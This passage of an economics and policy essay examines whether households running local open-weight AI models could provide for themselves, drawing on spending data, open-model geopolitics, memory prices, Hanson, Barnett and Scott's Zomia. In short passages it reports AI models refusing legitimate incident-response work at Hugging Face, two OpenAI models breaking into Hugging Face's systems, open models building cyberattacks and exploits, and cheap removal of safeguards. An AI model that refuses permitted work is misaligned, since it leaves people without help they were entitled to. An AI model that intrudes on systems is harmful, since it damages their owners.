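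A computer that a household already owns can become more capable as better models are released. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory stayed at 128 GB. The best model's index score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. Further gains depend on someone continuing to publish new models.

### What users get done

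*Are local LLMs worth it?* (Hegghammer 2026) gives one user's estimate of how much of his work a local model could do, which benchmarks don't measure. Hegghammer, an academic who studies jihadist propaganda, wanted to keep sensitive files off company servers, so in 2024 he paid £1,500 for two used graphics cards with 48 GB of memory between them. By October 2026 they could run Qwen3.8-27B at more than 50 tokens a second. He judges the model stronger than any ChatGPT model from before 2025 and thinks it could probably do 70 percent of the tasks he uses agents for (agents are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step jobs).

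He nevertheless calls the effort "a bit of a failure". The 70 percent is his own impression, not a count of completed tasks. He can't always tell beforehand whether a task belongs to the other 30 percent, so he is reluctant to use the model for anything important and urgent. He keeps it for simple bulk work, such as checking 3,000 files of notes for broken links. The largest open-weight models would do more, and he estimates that they are only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. But a machine to run them at home would cost £30,000 to £40,000, so he rents them from a data-center company.

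Ellis had a similar experience with the previous version, Qwen3.6-27B, on a card that cost about $12,000. The model examined confidential customer data and helped reveal that one customer had been under-reporting its licenses by a factor of four or five for more than a year. The recovered money paid for the card. But the model once read 27.3K as 273,000, and when Ellis asked it for new command ideas, it repeated the same few for half an hour. Ellis won't leave it to work alone on long tasks. Georgi Gerganov, who created a popular program for running models at home, said in a comment reposted by Willison (2026) that he used the same model almost daily for "small mundane tasks".

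All three are expert users who can recognize a wrong answer in their own field. A family asking about a child's fever or how to wire a battery often can't, so an unpredictable 30 percent is a bigger problem for them than for Hegghammer.

### Why people run their own models

The largest online meeting place for such users is probably r/LocalLLaMA, a forum on Reddit. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) started with 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from the forum, dating from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic, selected the most discussed ones on the relevant topics, and closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

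Control was a recurring motive. One member complained that a company had changed its model without notice and broken the member's working routine. Another used a model in therapy and had to keep patients' words private. Members also liked experimenting without worrying about usage fees. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online provider. Others wanted models that would not refuse requests, for uses from horror stories to erotic role-play.

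Difficult installation and weaker performance, especially in languages other than English, put people off. Cost was also an argument against local models. One member calculated that an Apple machine would have to run at its limit for six years before it became cheaper than buying the same work from OpenAI.

The study describes the forum's busiest discussions, so it can't show how common each motive is, even among members. The posts are also older than the models that Hegghammer and Ellis use. But more recent accounts give much the same reasons. Mattheij (2026), whose firm examines companies for investors, explains in *Local Inference with LLMs* that he proofreads its reports with a local model because sending them to an AI provider would break the firm's confidentiality agreements. He also doesn't want an outside party deciding what his firm may do.

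These are reasons to want independence from AI companies. None of them amounts to needing less money for food or rent.

### From advice to goods

The average American household spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the latest figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Consumer Expenditures*, 2026). Five categories accounted for 84 percent of that spending, and a model can help with something in each.

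| Category | Spending | What a model can supply | What needs a machine | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | $27,790 | Repair advice, building plans, permit forms | Power, heating, tools | Land, timber, the house |
| Transport | $13,492 | Fault diagnosis, route planning | The vehicle, a charger | Steel, tires, roads |
| Food | $10,633 | Planting plans, pest diagnosis, recipes | Pump, greenhouse, freezer | Land, water, seed, feed |
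| Personal insurance and pensions | $10,175 | Comparing policies, filling in claims | Nothing | Other people to share the risk |
| Health care | $6,470 | Explanations, reminders, insurance paperwork | Monitors, scanners | Drugs, nurses, surgeons |

Households spend little on advice alone. If a model were good enough to replace everything a family buys in education ($1,583), medical services ($1,260), reading matter ($114) and the miscellaneous items that include legal and accounting fees ($1,335), the family would save $4,292, or 5.2 percent of its budget. The actual saving would be smaller, because tuition also pays for a recognized degree and dentists do physical work. Whether the model lags the frontier by five months or twelve therefore makes hardly any difference to how much the family has to earn. A model could cut the larger bills only by running machines that make or do things.

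#### Housing and transport

Shelter is the largest item within housing, at $17,626, and covers rent, mortgage interest, property tax and upkeep. A model can help an owner fix a roof, which saves the roofer's fee but not the price of the shingles, and it can't make land cheaper. Average spending on rented homes rose 10.8 percent in 2025. If AI companies come to compete with people for land, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, shelter could take an even larger share.

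The household can do more of its own car repairs. With an electric car, which it would still have to buy, and enough solar panels, it can also avoid most of the $2,503 it spends on gasoline.

#### Food

The average household spends $988 a year, or 1.2 percent of its budget, on fruits and vegetables, the foods a garden can most easily provide. Growing all of them would barely change its finances. Grain is harder to produce on a small plot, and the household spends only $741 on cereals and bakery products combined. It spends more on meat, fish and eggs ($1,579), other groceries such as oils, snacks and prepared food ($2,539), and eating out ($4,142). It can save on eating out by cooking at home, with or without AI.

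#### Health care and insurance

Two-thirds of health spending, $4,310, is insurance. A small group can't easily provide this for itself because its costs would vary too much from year to year. Suppose that each year one household in a hundred needs treatment costing $200,000. If thousands of households shared the cost, each would pay a fairly steady $2,000 a year. In a village of ten households, each would pay nothing in about nine years out of ten and $20,000 in the tenth, or more if two households needed treatment. The village could save for such years, but one might come before it had saved enough. Better advice may prevent some illness, but the village would still have only ten households to share the cost of the rest.

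Much of what households spend on personal insurance and pensions goes to Social Security and retirement plans. A household that gives up its wages stops paying a large part of this, but it also stops earning the pension.

### Chores, panels and workshops

Much of what a household provides for itself never appears in its spending, because its members cook, clean and look after children without pay. In *The Future(s) of Unpaid Work*, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan to forecast how far machines could take over 17 such tasks. On average, the experts expected that 39 percent of the time people spend on a task could be automated within ten years. Their forecast was highest for grocery shopping and lowest for the physical care of children. The study did not test any machines, and most of the ten-year forecast period is still ahead.

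Automating chores saves time but usually no money. The saved time could still help a household provide for itself, because self-provision takes many hours of unpaid work. A robot that washed the dishes, for example, would leave a family more time to keep hens, can tomatoes and repair its own car.

AI has recently become better at working out what to do next in a physical task. Epoch AI tested models on 60 photographs from three IKEA furniture builds. The top score rose from 28 to 80 percent in the ten months to September 2026, with open-weight models about seven months behind. The models only had to reason about the pictures, not assemble the furniture. At 80 percent accuracy, a build that required ten such judgments would go entirely right about one time in nine, if mistakes were independent and went unnoticed. In practice a person would catch some of the mistakes, but that again requires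 someone to supervise.

A household robot has to be cheap to save its owner money. The average household spends $2,034 a year on household operations, such as cleaning, gardening and childcare. A $20,000 robot that lasted five years would cost $4,000 a year, nearly twice that total. It would make more sense for a dozen households that shared it, or for a family that valued its free time highly.

Solar panels have a better case because they replace something the household buys every day. The average household paid $4,931 in 2025 for utilities, fuels and public services, which include water and telephone as well as power. If panels and a battery cut this in half, they would save almost $2,500 a year, and a $25,000 system would pay for itself in about ten years. But households that can't afford the system and tenants with no roof save nothing. Hegghammer compares local AI with rooftop solar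 for this reason. Large installations produce more cheaply, and he suspects, without having seen data, that most people with panels on their own roofs are well off.

Small-scale fabrication benefits more directly from a good model. A household with a 3D printer or a computer-controlled cutter used to need someone who could draw the part, and a model can increasingly do that from a description. This is useful when a pump breaks and the manufacturer no longer sells the piece. It helps less with the household budget. The average household spends $2,355 a year on furnishings and equipment and $2,010 on clothing, but if it made some of these things itself, it would still have to buy plastic, plywood and cloth, in smaller quantities and at higher prices than a factory does. The machines may keep improving exponentially, as Gershenfeld and colleagues expect, but materials such as plywood won't improve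 at that rate.

### How much of the budget a household could cover

The table estimates what an average household could save, applying rather generous assumptions to the 2025 spending figures. The household owns a house with a sunny roof and a large garden. It has solar panels, a battery, an electric car, a workshop and a local model, and its members have time to use them.

| Item | Spending | Assumed saving | Amount |
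|---|---|---|---|
| Education, reading, miscellaneous | $3,032 | Half | $1,516 |
| Medical services | $1,260 | A quarter | $315 |
| Utilities, fuels and public services | $4,931 | Half | $2,466 |
| Gasoline | $2,503 | Three-quarters | $1,877 |
| Fruits and vegetables | $988 | Three-quarters | $741 |
| Meat, poultry, fish and eggs | $1,579 | A quarter | $395 |
| Eating out, after buying ingredients | $4,142 | A third | $1,381 |
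| Vehicle repairs, insurance and similar | $4,765 | A fifth | $953 |
| Furnishings and clothing | $4,365 | A quarter | $1,091 |
| Household operations | $2,034 | Half | $1,017 |
| **Total** | | | **$11,752** |

The savings come to 14 percent of the household's spending. Only the first two items, worth about 2 percent, come mainly from the model's advice. The panels and the car provide more than a third of the total savings, and a household could have both without AI.

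If the equipment cost $40,000 and lasted ten years, the household would also have to set aside $4,000 a year for it, which would reduce the saving to about 9 percent. The computer alone can use up much of what the household saves by running a model locally. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) reports that new laptops with enough memory for serious local AI cost up to $6,000. Over five years, that is up to $1,200 a year, compared with $240 for a $20 monthly subscription.

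Changing the assumptions helps, but not enough to fulfil Barber's hope of making wages irrelevant. If the household had no mortgage and no longer paid into pensions, and we generously count its shelter as free, the same savings would cover 22 percent of its remaining spending. If it produced all its food, energy, motor fuel, clothing and furniture, and also stopped paying for education, medical services, household help and the miscellaneous items, it would cover 35 percent of the average budget. The household would need a working farm and a small factory to do that, and would still have to pay for shelter, vehicles, health insurance and medicines.

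Many people who want independence would gladly live on less, but even the poorest fifth of American households spent an average of $37,935 in 2025. A household at that level that cut its spending by the same 14 percent would still have to spend about $32,500 a year. It would also find the equipment harder to buy, since a $5,000 graphics card costs more than a quarter of these households' average annual pre-tax income of $18,125.

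At late-2026 prices, a well-equipped household with its own land could plausibly cover between a tenth and a seventh of an average budget, or perhaps a fifth if it owned its home outright. That is enough to soften a cut in benefits or a few months without work, but the household could not credibly threaten to give up all its income unless it had savings or was ready to live far more poorly.

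## What self-providers still need from firms and states

A household that covers a seventh of its budget with its own garden, solar panels and workshop still has to buy the equipment, because it can't make a battery or a memory chip. This dependence matters more the more often the household must go back to the supplier. It can copy a model file for free and keep it for decades. Its computer will wear out after some years, and only a few companies make the parts. It needs land every day, and if it rents, it has to keep paying.

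### Who trains open-weight models, and why they give them away

Chinese companies train most of the strongest open-weight models. In spring 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Models from Z.ai and DeepSeek, also Chinese, scored between 146 and 147. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open model from August 2025, scored 141. The best closed model at the time, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159. Open models lagged closed ones by four months on average, which came to 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

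Moonshot has a practical reason to publish its weights. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of computing capacity. American export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since 2022. Once the weights are public, other firms can run the model on their own servers, so it reaches far more people than Moonshot could serve. Moonshot continues to sell subscriptions and paid access.

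The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) offers a more political explanation in a November report written with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees say China's government has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds and subsidized computing help the leading developers bear heavy losses. They add that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. The committees are arguing for restrictions and have reason to stress the state's role, but a company short of chips may well be following a government strategy too. If the committees are right, the supply of free models depends on Beijing's willingness to pay for it and on continued access to the American models, neither of which a self-provider can influence.

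License terms for open models are already changing. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* ("Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them for free," 2026) describes the new license for Kimi K3. A firm that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months. The threshold counts all of their revenue, so a cloud company with billions in sales may owe money as soon as it offers K3, while a start-up that earns $19 million entirely from hosting models pays nothing. Moonshot has talked with some hosts about taking up to 30 percent of the revenue.

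A family running a model at home owes nothing under these rules. But the rules may affect poorer users who rent an open model from a host, since a large host that has to share its revenue will probably charge more. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, also put conditions on its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, but kept the permissive license for Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on a single graphics card. Small models attract users, so a company has less reason to restrict them.

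Beijing may go further and limit foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss such limits. They might apply only to future models, and officials might never adopt them. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers would only have to register basic open tools, while the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China. Under such a system, models small enough to run at home would probably be the last to become unavailable abroad.

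### The American dispute over open weights

People can quickly lose access to a model that runs in someone else's data center. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for all users worldwide, The Straits Times reports. The government later lifted the controls on Fable. The shutdown seems to strengthen Barber's point about the killswitch, because the order could not have switched off a model on someone's own disk.

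The argument in Washington, however, has mostly concerned companies and national power. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July 24 letter signed by well over a hundred companies, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It argued that open weights lower costs, keep customers from being locked into one provider, and give cyber defenders tools as good as the attackers'. The letter conceded that nobody can recall a model after its release. Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed and Anthropic declined. Many signatories sell the chips or servers that open models run on, or use the models to cut their own costs.

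Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) made a similar case in August and opposed a ban on Chinese models. It compared such a ban to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blamed for raising prices and reducing choice at home while Chinese makers won markets abroad. It also warned that a few closed providers would hold too much power and could shape regulation to keep out competitors.

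One of its examples shows a practical use for an open model. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's models to help investigate, but the models refused much of the work because it resembled an attack. The staff then got help from a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A household might get similar refusals when it asks about medicines or electrical wiring, and a second model at home would then be useful.

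The House committees reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Brookings in November. They compared Chinese models to the cheap Huawei equipment that small American phone carriers bought despite official warnings. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove that equipment. Models are harder to trace because anyone can adapt and rename them. The report also cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Epoch AI estimates a slightly longer lag in cyber skills, six to seven months, but that is still short enough to be a concern.

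The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build an American open-weight alternative, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). A household could still run Qwen under those rules. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). If the bill succeeds, households would have a second source of models. But an attack traced to an open model could quickly weaken political support for open models, and a ban on publishing strong models would affect peaceful users too.

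### If the releases stop

A downloaded model would keep working even if every developer stopped publishing. It would lack information about events after its training, so a family using a model from August 2026 couldn't learn from it that regulators had withdrawn a medicine in 2029 unless someone supplied the model with the notice. If closed models kept improving, it would also fall further behind them. After five years, a last open release that started four months behind the frontier would be five years and four months behind.

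For many household jobs, such as repairing a pump, it hardly matters that companies have better models, because the job doesn't get any harder. It matters more when the household faces someone who uses a newer model, such as an insurer disputing a claim or a swindler writing convincing emails.

The software around the model ages faster. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. So the more capable open models become, the more a household with an internet connection needs prompt updates from the companies that make its other programs. The household can keep the model on an offline machine, but then it can't use that machine to order parts or read a weather forecast.

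Users could not easily train a replacement model. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 trillion trillion calculations. A graphics card performing 100 trillion calculations a second, a plausible rate for a top gaming card, would need about 1,800 years. With perfect coordination, 1,800 cards would take a year. At $5,000 each, they would cost about $9 million, before electricity, networking, failed attempts, data and staff. A village can't afford that, but a large university or a federation of many thousands of households might be able to.

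Self-providers would also need to know how to build a model. The computer scientist James Landay, in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), calls the release of weights alone "open distribution", because users can run the model but can't see its training data or reconstruct how its developer built it. Landay wants universities to train leading models and publish the data and code along with the weights. That would make users less dependent on AI companies, though most universities would need public money to do it.

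*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, contrasts this with the 1970s, when Californian hobbyists hoped that small, cheap computers would free people from the giant machines made by companies like IBM. Personal computers largely fulfilled that hope. AI improves with more computing power, data and electricity, so the leading systems have grown larger and more centralized. Models that run on home computers have improved too, as the last two years of laptop results show, but companies with big data centers trained them.

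### Memory chips

Self-providers can copy an open model's files but not the chips that run it. Nvidia designs the graphics cards that many home users buy, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes their processors. Three companies, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, held 90 percent of the market for DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer, in the second quarter of 2026, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows that they also make practically all the high-bandwidth memory used in AI accelerators. These companies can therefore shift production toward whichever customers pay more.

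Data centers have been paying more for memory. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that the contract price of a common two-gigabyte memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. A desktop with 128 GB of memory needs 64 of them, so the chips alone went from $557 to $3,072, before retail markup. In the third quarter, the memory industry's revenue was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, although it shipped only about 4 percent more memory. Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20 percent.

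AI agents run partly on ordinary servers, which use the same kind of memory as home computers, so households now compete with data centers for memory from the same factories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited memory sits in personal computers. After a backlash, he said people had taken the remark out of context.

Large buyers can also protect themselves with long-term supply contracts, which no household can get. More of them now sign such contracts, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese report on forecasts by the research firm TrendForce, says that the supply of PC memory may shrink in 2027 as makers shift capacity to servers. Prices should rise more slowly, though. The quarterly forecasts in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After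 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) add up to a further increase of 8 to 31 percent over 2027.

So far the problem is price, since the makers still sell to anyone who pays. A household that already has a suitable machine can wait several years to replace it, and a village could buy a shared spare. High profits also attract new suppliers. Counterpoint Research puts the share of CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, at 10 percent, up from 4 percent a year earlier. More factories should eventually ease the shortage, whereas a shortage of land would be much harder to relieve.

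### Hanson's argument against self-sufficiency

In *Dreams of Autarky* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people who write about the future regularly overlook this kind of dependence. He observes that they like to imagine space colonies that need almost nothing from Earth, or a household factory that can make any object from a digital design. Real towns have instead grown rich by specializing and buying goods from distant places, made with parts from still more distant places. The gains from specialization far exceed the cost of transport, even though the transport looks wasteful. Hanson suspects that human minds find this hard to picture because they evolved in small tribes that supplied most of their own needs.

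Dreams of self-provision, such as the household factory, leave out much of what production requires. When Hanson wrote, manufacturing accounted for about 15 percent of GDP and manufacturing machines for about 5 percent, so cheaper machines would reduce only that 5 percent. A single device that made everything at home would also have to handle quality control, waste and its own errors for any product its owner chose.

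Hanson's main point is that making things at home has to be compared with buying them, because better tools help specialists as well as the isolated household. Suppose a homemade shirt takes ten hours and a factory shirt costs one hour's wages. If AI cuts the homemade shirt to five hours and the factory shirt to fifteen minutes' wages, making a shirt goes from ten times as much work as buying one to twenty times, even though it takes half as long as before.

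Part of the essay is out of date. Hanson put software that could pass for a person in conversation on the same list of dreams, and expected useful knowledge to remain scattered among many narrow programs and human workers. One program with broad knowledge now fits on a home graphics card. Self-providers can fairly reply that general-purpose AI makes it easier to do without specialists. A family had to hire a plumber, a vet and a bookkeeper because no one could learn all three jobs in one lifetime. A local model can supply much of what they know, though it is still unreliable.

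But specialists also save money by keeping expensive equipment busy. A $30,000 machine that lasts ten years costs $2 an hour if a workshop runs it for 1,500 hours a year, but $600 an hour if a family runs it for five. A model can explain how to use the machine, but that doesn't change these costs. The family's best option is to share the machine with many neighbors, which brings back some of the specialization the family hoped to avoid. Hanson was wrong about what one program could do, but making that program still takes the worldwide division of labor that the essay describes.

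Hanson asked whether people would choose self-sufficiency, and assumed they had something to sell. A family with no income can't buy even a cheap factory shirt, so a homemade one only has to be better than no shirt.

### Whether excluded people could trade among themselves

The hopeful argument is that many such families might not each need to be self-sufficient, because they could trade with each other, as people did before AI.

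1. AI systems and robots come to do everything their owners want, so companies stop hiring most people and stop buying from them.
2. The people they exclude still have their skills and their needs. A baker can still make bread for a plumber, who can still fix the baker's sink.
3. Machines elsewhere don't make either of them worse at their work.
4. They can therefore produce and exchange what they did before, and be no poorer than they were.

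The conclusion also assumes that people in the excluded group still have everything they used to work with. The baker needs flour, an oven, fuel and a room to bake in. If the baker bought flour from a large mill that now sells only to richer customers, someone in the group must grow and mill the grain.

Fifty million excluded people would include chemists, engineers and nurses, and could perhaps keep their own drug factories and steelworks running. A village would be too small to do this, and it couldn't pay for antibiotics or memory chips if no one outside wanted its goods or labor. Hanson's point about specialization is therefore a much stronger objection to a separate village than to a separate economy the size of a country.

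Even a large group could gradually lose its land through voluntary sales. If a company offers a farmer several times what a field earns in the local economy, the farmer gains by selling and can live well on the money. The neighbors lose a supplier, and the remaining owners have a little less reason to stay. To keep its land, the group would need an agreement not to sell to outsiders, and each member would be tempted to break it as the offers rose.

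### Wages, land and higher bidders

Matthew Barnett has made the best-known economic argument that AI could raise demand for land while lowering wages. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers AI that can replace people in every job, including physical work. A simple equation for the economy's output, Y, is

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where A is the level of technology, L is labor, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. As in Barber's argument, wages equal what one more worker would add to output, and rent likewise equals what one more unit of land would add. AI workers count as labor, so companies can increase L by building more of them. They can also build more capital, but nobody can increase W.

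Suppose that *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, and that labor and capital both grow thirteenfold while technology stays the same. Each worker then has as much capital as before but only a thirteenth as much land. Wages fall by about 23 percent, and the rent on each acre rises about tenfold.

In the past, wages could not stay below what a person needs to live, because workers would die and the resulting shortage would raise wages for the survivors. Barnett points out that AI removes this floor. Companies can keep adding AI workers as long as each one covers the cost of its own hardware and electricity, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. In January 2025, Barnett guessed that the chance of wages falling below subsistence was about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century.

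A common reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but says it doesn't determine how much the weaker party earns. A person could always find some work and still earn too little to buy enough food.

Barnett takes more seriously the reply that AI would speed up invention. After the Industrial Revolution, technology improved faster than the population grew, and wages rose. Barnett thinks the same could happen for many years after such AI arrives, but not forever, because physical limits must eventually slow invention. In the illustration, a 29 percent improvement in technology would bring wages back to where they started, but it would also push rents up further, to thirteen times their old level. In this equation, wages fall relative to land rents as the number of workers grows,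 whatever happens to technology, so tenants could still do badly while wages are rising.

Inventions that save land would help self-providers more directly. If a greenhouse grew the same food on a tenth of the area, its tenant could pay ten times the rent per acre and be no worse off. The equation also assumes that land stays about equally important to production. Companies might bid less for farmland than the equation implies if they put their machines in deserts or at sea.

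Barnett stresses that people could live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity even if their wages fell below subsistence. *All Watched Over* adds that people and legislators can choose how to trade efficiency against individual freedom. For instance, a government could reserve farmland for people or tax AI companies and share out the money. These are reasonable answers to the fear of starvation, but they make the self-provider depend on the state again, and on having enough influence to make it act.

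The 2026 memory market is a small example of people being outbid. They kept the computers they had, but data centers bid up the price of memory until fewer people bought new ones. Memory makers can build more factories when prices rise, whereas a higher price for land mostly determines who gets it.

### When rent rises tenfold

Imagine two families in the same village with identical plots. One rents its plot for $1,500 a year and the other owns its plot outright. Each family produces $9,000 worth of food and goods a year, which it consumes or trades with neighbors, and spends $2,000 on seed, parts and repairs. Then a company looking for sites for solar farms and data centers offers ten times the tenant's rent for any plot in the district.

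| Per year | Tenant before | Tenant after | Owner before | Owner after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of what the family produces | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Seed, parts and repairs | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Rent | $1,500 | $15,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Left to live on | $5,500 | −$8,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |

The tenant has to leave because the new rent is more than everything the plot produces. Neither family has become less skilled, and both still have willing neighbors to trade with. To pay the rent and still have $5,500 left, the tenant would have to produce $22,500 a year, two and a half times as much as before. A better local model is unlikely to raise output that much on the same land.

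The family that owns its plot can stay, unless it doesn't earn the money to pay a tax on the land's new value. It can also rent out the plot for $15,000, more than twice what it clears by working the land, and live elsewhere on the income. Either way, it is safe for now. But if most of its neighbors were tenants, it has lost the people who bought its eggs and repaired its roof, and its grown children can't afford a plot nearby.

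In the game between ruler and citizen, the tenant's exit payoff has fallen below zero, although no ruler has done anything to the family. The owner's payoff has held up because the family has a deed, but the deed protects them only while a court will enforce it against a company that wants the field.

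## How people have kept out of a state's reach

A family that relies on a deed gets part of its protection from the state it hopes to do without. People who lived outside states had no deeds. The best-known account of how they kept their food and freedom is *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), by the American political scientist James C. Scott.

James C. Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed* is about Zomia, the uplands of mainland Southeast Asia. Zomia stretches from central Vietnam to northeastern India and includes parts of four Chinese provinces. About a hundred million people from minority groups live there. Scott argues that they should be understood as runaways who, over two thousand years, left the valleys to escape slavery, conscription, taxes, forced labor, epidemics and war. The valley kingdoms saw them as leftovers from an earlier stage of history.

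The valley kingdoms lived on irrigated rice. A king needed many people growing it near the court, where officials could count both the people and the sacks of rice. Scott imagines a landscape designed to frustrate that king and finds that the hills match it fairly well. An existing state would spend more on soldiers and officials in the hills than it could collect there. No local strongman could gather enough grain and followers to found a new state, and slave raiders and bandits could take more elsewhere.

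### What each feature denied a ruler

Rough country made people hard to reach. A traveler in the late nineteenth century saw no carts during his whole time in Guizhou, in southwestern China, where porters and pack animals carried all the trade. Armies also struggled to feed themselves in rough country. Scott quotes an account of soldiers who chased a fleeing king through a district with too few villages to feed them, where many died of hunger, disease and exhaustion.

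Moving away denied a ruler a fixed place to tax and a steady supply of workers. French officials in colonial Laos complained that whole villages left when their duties, such as maintaining a nearby road, became too heavy. Most hill people had little to lose by leaving because they practiced shifting cultivation, clearing a patch of forest, planting it for a few seasons and then clearing another. The anthropologist Edmund Leach, on whom Scott draws heavily, contrasted the Kachin of northern Burma with their Shan neighbors in the valleys. Shan villagers had put years of work into their rice fields and stayed with them, whereas a Kachin who disliked the chief could settle somewhere else.

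The crops themselves were hard to tax. A shifting cultivator might grow sixty or more kinds, which ripened at different times in scattered plots. Root crops such as cassava and sweet potatoes can stay in the ground for up to two years after they ripen, so there is no granary to plunder, and soldiers have to dig them up one by one. They are also heavy for their value. Cassava takes less labor for its yield than any other crop. Nomads could plant it, leave, and return in the second or third year to dig it up. A fire would destroy only the leaves.

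A farmer might therefore choose a crop that yields less. Suppose a rice field yields 100 and the king's men take 40, while the same field planted with cassava yields 80 and they take 5. The farmer keeps 60 with rice and 75 with cassava.

Appropriability is how easily a ruler can find, measure and carry off what people produce. In the game between ruler and citizen, a household with an exit payoff of 0.6 has no reason to leave if the ruler can then take 0.7. If its food is so hard to find and carry that the ruler can take only 0.1, leaving is worth 0.5, so the household leaves.

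When settlements were small and scattered, a state's officials had to make a separate trip for every small haul. The extreme case is the Karen people who fled the Burmese army in recent decades. Their home villages had 15 to 25 households, but the settlements where they took refuge seldom had more than seven, and under further pressure they split into family groups. They gave up most of their schooling, trade and religious life. Scott doubts that anyone can live this way for long. Several families together can guard against raiders, keep birds and pests off the fields, and feed a neighbor who falls ill. A family on its own has too few people to do this reliably, just as a village of ten households has too few to spread the cost of medical bills.

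Finally, many hill groups had no chief, or only one with little power. A state that can't govern people directly needs someone who will pass on its orders, deliver tribute and, if necessary, serve as a hostage. When the British took over upper Burma in the 1880s, their chief commissioner found that he had to conquer the Kachin "hill by hill" and could not negotiate with the Chin as a people, because each headman spoke for one village or at most a few. So the British created a chief in one Chin area. With their backing, he gave lavish community feasts, which raised his standing. More than a quarter of the Chin in that division soon joined a new cult that rejected community feasts. The Lisu of northern Thailand named a headman to please the lowland officials but made sure to pick someone without influence.

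Scott borrows the phrase "jellyfish tribes" for such groups, because a ruler finds nothing solid to take hold of. He also notes that small headless groups "impede collective action of any kind". A people without a spokesman has nobody for the ruler to threaten and nobody to make demands on its behalf. These societies had a good deal of protection but very little leverage, and Scott writes that they rarely challenged the state itself.

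Hill peoples were not self-sufficient either. Virtually every group sold something in the lowland markets, such as cotton, tea, tobacco or opium. They also depended on tools and plants from elsewhere, and new ones made it easier to move out of a state's reach. Steel axes greatly reduced the work of clearing forest. Maize from the Americas let them farm land too high or too dry for rice. The Hmong, for example, grew opium, which thrives only above 900 meters, but hill rice generally fails above 1,000 meters. Relying on rice would have confined them to that narrow band. Maize let them settle another 300 meters up, where officials were even less likely to bother them.

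### Hirschman on societies that keep splitting

In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) looked at stateless peoples to ask what happens to politics when leaving is always easy. He started from a passage in Rousseau about two savages who quarrel over a meal. After a few blows, the loser ends the quarrel by going off to find food elsewhere. Anthropologists had since found real groups that behaved rather like this. Among the Nambikwara of Brazil, families left a chief who was too demanding or bad at finding food, and a band could change beyond recognition within a few months. The Mbuti of the Central African forest moved camp about once a month and used the move to separate people who were not getting along.

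In Hirschman's view, this habit kept groups small, because every serious quarrel split them, and so no central authority emerged. It also kept voice weak, because people who can always walk away from a dispute have little reason to develop ways of settling it, and the less they develop them, the more they rely on walking away. The pattern was very stable, even though individual bands came and went.

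Hirschman was less sure whether leaving improved the band that people left. If they left after a quarrel, those who remained were probably glad to see them go. If they left because another band had a better leader, their old leader had a reason to do better, like a shopkeeper who loses customers. The anthropologists had recorded little about this. Hirschman guessed that bands losing members did improve to some extent, since otherwise the well-run bands would have absorbed the others. He allowed, though, that bands may have stayed separate because they work badly above a certain size.

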